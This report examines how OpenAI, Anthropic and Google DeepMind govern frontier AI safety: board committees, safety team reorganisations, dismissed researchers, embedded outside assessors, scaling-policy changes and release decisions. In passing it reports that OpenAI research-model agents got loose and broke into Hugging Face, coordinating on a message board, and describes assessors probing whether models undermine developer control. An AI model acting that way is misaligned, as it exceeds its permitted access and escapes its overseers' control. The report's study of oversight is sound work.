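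The board's Safety and Security Committee has become much more powerful since OpenAI created it in May 2024. At first, it could make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI also gave the committee authority to delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's safety concerns.

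In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. A memorandum with California's attorney general gave the committee explicit power to halt a model's release, even if the model met the company's safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker noted that the foundation kept the right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

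This arrangement is an improvement on 2023. The committee can object to one model without trying to remove the chief executive, and OpenAI cannot withdraw that power by rewriting its safety framework. The attorney general also has an interest in whether the company keeps the agreement.

Independence is harder to secure because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces this problem in his case. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings as a non-voting observer.

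Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A committee with a veto matters more when a model has passed its tests and the chief executive wants to release it, but the directors still have doubts. To act on those doubts, they would need evidence beyond a summary that recommends release.

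The committee's power concerns releases, so if it waited for a launch decision, it would never have reviewed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It can also require changes to safety procedures, which could include rules for research, but it would first have to know that something was wrong in research.

### Safety staff inside or outside research

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese and gave her the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

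*WIRED* reported the merger on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company did not yet know that its agents were loose, so the merger cannot have been a response to the incident.

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of that month and divided up the team's work. A spokesperson denied this to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI systems' ability to improve themselves, who all reported to Jain as head of safety.

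The two sides agree on most of the facts, and OpenAI does not deny that separate people are responsible for separate risks. They disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. OpenAI had described a similar arrangement in April 2025, when it said preparedness work was spread over several groups, so the change in 2026 may have been smaller than the word "disbanded" suggests.

Constantin raised a more important objection, that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that a model can break into some company networks, and the self-improvement lead finds that it can run experiments with little help. Each may consider their own result acceptable. But a model with both abilities might steal computing power and use it to develop itself further, and neither lead is responsible for assessing that risk. OpenAI could answer that this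 is Jain's job, which is fair if she has the staff and time to study how the risks combine, but less so if she mainly receives separate reports.

Placing safety staff in research teams has considerable advantages. They know which experiments are running, and they see a model while it is still in training, when researchers can correct a problem more easily than in the week before launch. In June 2026, a safety researcher working beside the people who ran the hacking tests might have recognised the agents' message board as something new, whereas a separate team that saw models only shortly before release would have missed it.

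A separate safety team is not guaranteed influence either. Superalignment had famous leaders and a public promise of resources, yet it could not get the computing power it wanted. An executive who runs both research and safety can assign staff and computing power to a safety problem without negotiating with another department.

The same executive also has to deliver better models. If a safety lead wants to stop a training run and a research lead does not, Glaese can settle the disagreement before Altman or the board hears about it. The safety lead's pay and promotion may depend on the person whose project they want to stop. This is why the three lines of defence keep risk oversight separate from research.

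A company can get most of the benefits of both embedded and separate safety teams by placing the people who run tests and build safeguards within research teams, while a small separate group combines their results and reports to someone outside the research organisation. This group would need direct access to raw findings and the right to take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee. The Safety Advisory Group could perhaps do this job, but it would need members whose careers do not depend on the research organisation.

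### Who may object

Employees are often the first to know that a formal process has failed, but OpenAI's exit terms once gave them a strong reason to keep quiet. In May 2024, *Vox* reported that the company had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign even though his shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then said it would not take back earned shares, and it released former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

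The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet covered by any law. OpenAI pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline.

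The exit terms threatened former employees, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers at the start of October 2026 raised the question of what current employees could safely do. Of the three, Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases.

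OpenAI told CBS News that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). About a week later, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company said the researchers had violated "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

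Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed that the rules were clear. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and understood that senior people supported his work.

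An executive had given Wang access to their email for recruiting, and she had asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it. She said that the IT department did not remove it, that she then opened a sensitive message by accident, and that she reported this within minutes. All three denied leaking information about new model designs to *The Information*, a technology news site. They also said that nobody had asked them about a board-level memo they were rumoured to have shared.

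Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has good reason to be strict, because its staff handle information that could help a competitor or an attacker, and it may know things about the three researchers that it cannot publish. The researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct well. Their account is more detailed than the company's, which makes it easier to check but not necessarily true. OpenAI could settle one important point by publishing the rules on contact with outside investigators that applied in August and September.

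Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss METR's main contact for how he spoke to METR, a researcher who reads about it will probably say less to the next investigator unless the company explains what he did wrong. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The company would benefit from doing so even if all three dismissals were justified.

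It could also change who approves such dismissals. Many banks require the board's audit committee to agree before managers can remove the head of internal audit, since managers might otherwise remove someone for finding problems. Similarly, OpenAI could require the Safety and Security Committee's approval before dismissing anyone who is working on an incident investigation. The three researchers sent their letter to that committee only after they had lost their jobs.

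David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the same period and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but that the stakes of its failures were rising with its models' abilities, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He praised his former colleagues' intelligence and intentions but complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

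OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the monitoring of its models. It also said it was ensuring that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, Constantin reported. These measures are sensible, but most do not address Robinson's point about pace. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra that week was a better answer, because it showed that a launch could wait. Robinson could publish his criticism without OpenAI threatening his shares, which is progress since 2024, but he did so after leaving.

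### What the embedded assessors may see and say

Outside assessors can ask questions without risking a career at the company, but until recently OpenAI gave them limited access. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, mostly through a remote connection to the model, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Assessors working this way can measure what a finished model does, but they could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

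On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In the following weeks, researchers and OpenAI proposed what this should mean. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI's list of priorities and principles included time to fix problems before assessors published them.

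OpenAI announced the first assessments on 16 November and chose four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

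METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

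Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's task looked much like contract work for OpenAI. The other three have more independent roles and important subjects, but all four will mainly study models, tests and monitors. None has the task of finding out why staff let work continue after an alarm, a question METR's investigators also could not examine in the summer.

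#### Access

Depending on the assessment, OpenAI will give Transluce access to source code, training data, monitoring records, conversations with staff, and models at different stages of training. Transluce will also see at least one model that only OpenAI uses internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning and documents from safety cases. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

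Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo Research's staff may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

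This rule largely prevents worried employees from speaking to the assessors in confidence. Someone who believed that managers had ignored a warning would have to let OpenAI know that they wanted to discuss it with the assessors. Some control over these conversations is reasonable, since a casual remark could reveal a trade secret. But OpenAI could protect its secrets by checking what the assessors publish, without learning who has spoken to them.

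#### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI's protocols require disclosure of conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods, which normally limit how soon someone can move between an assessor and the company it assessed. Such rules are useful in a field this small. Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI.

Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and office space. OpenAI also reviews and approves each person Transluce sends. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but an assessor that wants to return has some reason not to send the researcher OpenAI would find most troublesome. Goodfire has a different potential conflict. Mowshowitz relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and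 that Goodfire had declined.

#### Publication

Assessors can publish more freely than METR could in June. Transluce has editorial control over its report, although OpenAI may ask it to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed but cannot object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Both assessors can explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also list the access it asked for and did not get.

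Apollo Research can publish something it learned in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research's researchers can establish it independently. This guards against rumours, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of a true but awkward statement. Apollo Research may then report that OpenAI withheld confirmation.

A more serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the research model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

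#### Disputes

Transluce first takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take them to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it may also raise concerns with the committee directly. None of the assessors can stop a training run or a release, but Transluce will give the committee its complete findings, including everything it cannot publish. The directors who can halt a release will then have some evidence that managers did not select or summarise.

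## Anthropic: a scaling policy, a named officer and a trust

Anthropic's two best-known safety arrangements date from 2023. The Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, sets out how staff test a model and who decides what happens next. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose most of its directors. The company has since rewritten much of the policy. When it went public in November 2026, it gave its founders new voting rights alongside the trust's.

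### How the policy works inside the company

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a policy of this kind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It based the original policy on AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level includes protections against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. Level 2 was the normal standard for Anthropic's models until 2025. Level 3 applies when a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

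Version 2.2 of the scaling policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, described the internal process for assessing new models. Staff first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one to go through full testing. The main signals were six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. If the model qualified, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran most of the tests for dangerous abilities. Staff wrote up the results in a capability report, and the internal Alignment Stress Testing team looked for weaknesses in the report's argument.

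The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the model had reached a threshold and, if so, whether the stronger safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the trust their decision, the report and any comments from staff or outside experts. They did not need approval from either body. A director could object, but that meant asking two senior colleagues to reverse a decision they had just made.

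The Responsible Scaling Officer also checked major contracts against the policy, interpreted its unclear passages, made sure safety work had enough resources and told the board about serious breaches. Giving these duties to one named person makes accountability clearer than it has been at OpenAI, where responsibility for catastrophic risks has moved between several people and teams.

The officer's independence is more doubtful. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024. Kaplan understands the models very well, and colleagues cannot easily ignore him. But he also helps to lead the research he may have to restrain, a conflict that banks normally avoid by not letting the head of trading serve as chief risk officer. He also owns a large stake in the company.

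Staff could report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and a complaint about the officer could go to a board member. Anthropic promised in the policy to protect staff who made reports from retaliation. It also committed not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. It has admitted to small breaches, such as finishing a round of tests three days late in 2024. The reporting channel covers only breaches of the policy as written, so it is less useful to an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak.

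### Applying the third safety level in 2025

The process had its first serious trial in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. In one of Anthropic's tests, participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, some with the model's help and others with only the internet. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would significantly increase the risk of a catastrophe, so this result alone was not decisive. For every earlier model, Anthropic had been able to rule out that the model had reached the threshold for level 3. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied level 3 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had reached the threshold.

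Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed for this uncertainty by letting the company put the level 3 safeguards in place while it tested further to confirm that the model did not need stronger ones. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations as they happen and block help with these weapons. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them and staff would be more likely to notice.

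The process worked well in this case. The evidence was ambiguous, and the people in charge chose the more expensive option without waiting for proof of danger.

A less reassuring amendment, recorded in Anthropic's log of changes, narrowed the level 3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before the company announced the new safeguards. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later took part in the Hugging Face investigation, objected that a company should not quietly weaken a standard just before it has to meet it.

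The narrower standard may have been sensible, because it is extremely hard to stop a skilled employee who already works with the weights from stealing them, and a model that might only just belong at level 3 may not justify the effort. But Anthropic must have known how hard such theft is to prevent well before May. The change would have been easier to trust if the company had made it months earlier or explained at the time which protections it could not yet provide.

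### What happened to the promise to pause

The original policy committed Anthropic to pause training or delay a release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. This was probably the policy's strongest clause, because it applied regardless of what competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that clause in February 2026 and changed several other commitments.

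| Subject | Original policy, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training or delay release if safeguards are not ready | Delay if Anthropic leads the field and its leaders see a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Requirements that Anthropic must meet alone | Largely recommendations for the whole industry |
| Preparing for the next level | Write the level 4 tests before training a level 3 model | Public but non-binding goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
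| Regular assessment | Tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | Risk Reports every three to six months |

Anthropic's new commitment to delay is much weaker than the old one. *TIME* reported in February that the company's leaders must believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Both are matters of judgement, and the first lets them avoid a delay whenever a competitor is close. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so by his account a competitor would be close most of the time.

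Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had been hard to apply, because tests could show that a model might be dangerous without establishing that it was. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Some of the strongest security protections might be impossible for one company to build without government help. Kaplan told *TIME* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on.

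If a careful company pauses and less careful ones take its customers and researchers, overall risk may rise. A strict pause rule can also distort testing, because evaluators who know that a bad result would halt the company are under pressure to find that the model falls just short of the threshold.

Critics replied that a company can rewrite its own rule when the rule starts to constrain it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of deception, but it largely supports the critics' point, since nobody outside the company could rely on the promise to pause once keeping it would hurt the company.

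The timing gives the critics some support. By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it difficult to show that its models could not do the work of a junior AI researcher, another of its thresholds. In February, it published a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, so that it did not have to rely on capability tests alone. It dropped the unconditional pause later that month, when models were approaching the levels at which the clause would have mattered most. This does not prove that Anthropic was trying to avoid a pause.

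GovAI concluded that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the new reports still relied largely on what Anthropic said about itself.

Outside review could partly address this last problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers how the company selects reviewers for its Risk Reports, what access they get and what their reviews contain. A reviewer who can publicly disagree with a Risk Report may be more useful than a promise to pause that nobody outside the company could enforce. However, the policy is still voluntary, and Anthropic can amend it again.

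### What the trust can do

Under the 2025 version of the policy, amendments needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust. The people who choose the directors therefore have some influence over how easily Anthropic can change the policy.

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who are often paid partly in shares, so both groups benefit when the company makes more money. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that Anthropic wanted a board whose incentives fitted its public mission better. Anthropic gave the trust Class T shares, which have no economic value but let the trustees elect directors.

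The trust's power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, said that the trust would at first choose one of five directors and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Trustees would also receive advance notice of certain important board decisions. The trust can now appoint and remove the directors in four of the board's seven seats.

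The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

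The trust's power to choose a majority of directors also matters only if it fills the seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reported in early October 2026 that one of the trust's four seats was vacant. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of whom were Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. If the board split along those lines while the seat was empty, the trust's directors could not outvote the others, and the chief executive could break the tie.

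The trust's power over a particular model is also unclear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, described the trust as able to stop company decisions. But Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required managers to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

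If managers went ahead with a release against the trustees' wishes, the trustees could replace directors, who could in turn replace the chief executive. This is a slow way to stop a release and resembles the blunt power that OpenAI's board used in 2023. It is better suited to changing a company's direction over several years.

When Anthropic announced the trust, it described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It did not publish the trust agreement, so outsiders could not check the details. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees, acting together, can now overrule the trust.

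Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes only on certain matters. The staff might therefore decide the outcome of a dispute between the founders and the trust. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its safety mission, so they could be a useful check on the founders. But they would also have a great deal of money at stake, as OpenAI's employees did when they sided with their chief executive in 2023.

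### The founders' votes and the duties of a public company

Before the flotation, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would receive extra votes for the first time, to help insulate them from pressure from outside shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the prospectus set up five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale.

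The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so they can choose the three directors whom the trust does not appoint. Outside shareholders can vote but cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. If he is right, the trust may have more influence over who succeeds the founders than over what the founders do.

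Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burned through billions of dollars. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place if the company missed a revenue target. Outside shareholders cannot remove the founders, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to keep employees whose wealth is in the company.

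Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its prospectus, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement protects directors who delay a profitable model for the sake of safety.

The law is much less likely to force directors to delay one. They have wide discretion over how to strike the balance, and only shareholders can sue over it, so a member of the public who fears harm from a model cannot. At a listed company, shareholders who sue must hold at least $2 million worth of shares or 2% of the total, whichever is less.

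The duties that come with a stock market listing are easier to enforce. Anthropic must publish quarterly results and audited annual accounts, and investors can sue if it misleads them about something important. A false statement about its safety procedures could cost it money as well as embarrass it. This risk also gives its lawyers a reason to keep its safety promises vague.

Although Anthropic can opt out of some rules on board independence, it must still have an independent audit committee. The committee's legal duties concern the accounts, but Anthropic could also have it check whether staff follow the scaling policy.

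### The delay announced in November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after the flotation, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry needed to slow down enough to develop AI safely, though he thought stopping altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to better secure its model weights and align its models.

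According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and limited the internal deployment of one model pending more tests. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, and had already moved dozens in recent months.

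Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. The company calls this an experiment. The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, and to give staff time to study a model before they rely on it. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

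The delay to training may have little effect on the overall pace of development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). One likely reason for the low figure is that Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments in the meantime, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

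The forecasters thought the 14-day wait could matter more. They estimated that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures are uncertain and measure only the delay. Six weeks of work by more than 100 extra people could make the next model considerably harder to steal, even if it arrived almost as soon.

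Some observers doubted that the delay was real. One reader who replied to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose such a claim if it were false. Anthropic could answer the first reader's question by letting an embedded assessor compare the delay with its earlier training plans.

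Amodei announced these measures in an essay on his personal website. In the passage about the training delay, he attributes the decision only to "we". News reports at the time did not mention a vote by the board, advice from the trust or approval by the Responsible Scaling Officer. Any of them may have been involved, but the public cannot tell whether they influenced the decision.

The delay does not appear to have come from a rule either. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He did not link this to a threshold in the scaling policy, and version 3.0 had removed the clause that would have required a pause. The change was also fairly sudden, since a month earlier Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The company could presumably reverse it just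 as quickly.

The structure may still have helped. The founders did not need to fear that shareholders would vote them out, and the company's public purpose gave the directors legal protection. Neither protection was tested much, however, because Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A delay that sent the price down sharply would better show how well the structure protects safety decisions.

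Outside pressure is another possible explanation for the delay. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, and on the day of the flotation more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. But the delay was also consistent with views Amodei had expressed before the protest. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down.

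On the public evidence, the decisions depended heavily on Amodei. Anthropic's structure allows a cautious chief executive to slow down, but neither the trust, the board nor the Responsible Scaling Officer is known to have stopped him from going ahead. They may have done so privately, or he may never have given them reason to.

Amodei said that the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. Before then, the company could publish the standard it wants to meet and ask the directors chosen by the trust to confirm, with advice from an outside reviewer, that it has met it. Otherwise, the people who want to start training the model will also decide whether it is safe to begin.

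## Google DeepMind and xAI: a large parent company and a new entrant

OpenAI and Anthropic had to design their boards, safety committees and reporting lines while they grew, whereas Google DeepMind could take much of this structure from its parent company. Google was almost 25 years old when it formed the laboratory in 2023, and its listed parent, Alphabet, already had an audit committee, compliance staff and a very experienced security department. Elon Musk founded xAI in the same year with 11 colleagues and had to build such functions from nothing. Comparing the two companies is therefore a good way to examine whether established corporate structure makes AI development safer.

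### How Google merged two laboratories

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, which was based in California and worked more closely with Google's product teams.

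In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis ran the new unit. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, said the merger would speed up the company's progress in AI. DeepMind had once tried to keep its distance from Google's business, but the merged unit went on to build Gemini, Google's main family of models. The team behind the Gemini app joined Google DeepMind in 2024.

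Alphabet's directors oversee this work along with advertising, cloud computing and much else. Some of them sit with senior managers on an AGI Futures Council, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The council makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities. Google does not describe it as having any power over particular releases, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

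### From a test result to a release decision

Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, in April 2026. The framework's main capability thresholds, Critical Capability Levels, mark abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1 added a lower set, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm.

Suppose a new Gemini model is unusually good at hacking. Before its first external release, staff test it and compare the results with an alert threshold set slightly below the critical level. If the model crosses the alert threshold, they work out how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. If it has reached the critical level, they add safeguards, try to defeat them, and write a safety case for the release. They can release the model to customers only after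 "the appropriate governance function" accepts the safety case.

Google DeepMind does not identify this function in the framework, but it was more specific in version 2.0, from February 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, quoted a passage from that version assigning approval of response plans to bodies "such as" three councils. One was the AGI Safety Council, led in 2025 by Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder. The others were the Responsibility and Safety Council, which Google DeepMind (2025) says monitors emerging risks and reviews safety assessments, and Google's own Trust & Compliance Council.

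In its progress report, Google said that another body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, approves model releases. Products built on the models go through separate reviews. The forum may well be the unnamed function in the framework, but Google did not say so or list the forum's members.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, welcomed the new thresholds but criticised this vagueness. The framework's governance section is three sentences long and does not specify who makes which decision, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Google may have clear internal rules on all of this, as one would expect of a company its size. But outsiders can find only several committees that might be responsible for a release at Google, whereas at Anthropic they can find a named officer who is responsible.

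The framework also gives decision-makers a lot of discretion. When they judge the risk of misuse, they may consider what other companies' models can already do. If a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can treat its own release as adding little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, they can all justify weakening their safeguards to match the least careful developer's.

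Google's safeguards against misuse apply only to external releases. For models that could speed up AI research or evade human control, Google also requires a review before "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating research or building security systems. It does not require these deployment safeguards for further development of a model, so a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in might not be reviewed at Google either.

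### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's equivalent of OpenAI's system cards. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told *TechCrunch* that the release was "experimental". She said Google had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

Doshi's explanation is partly reasonable, because companies learn a lot from early users and a report on a model soon becomes outdated if the model is about to change. But within days Google had offered the experimental model free to anyone with the Gemini app. A model's danger depends on what it can do and who can use it, and calling it experimental did not change either. The explanation also did not cover Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available and had no model card either.

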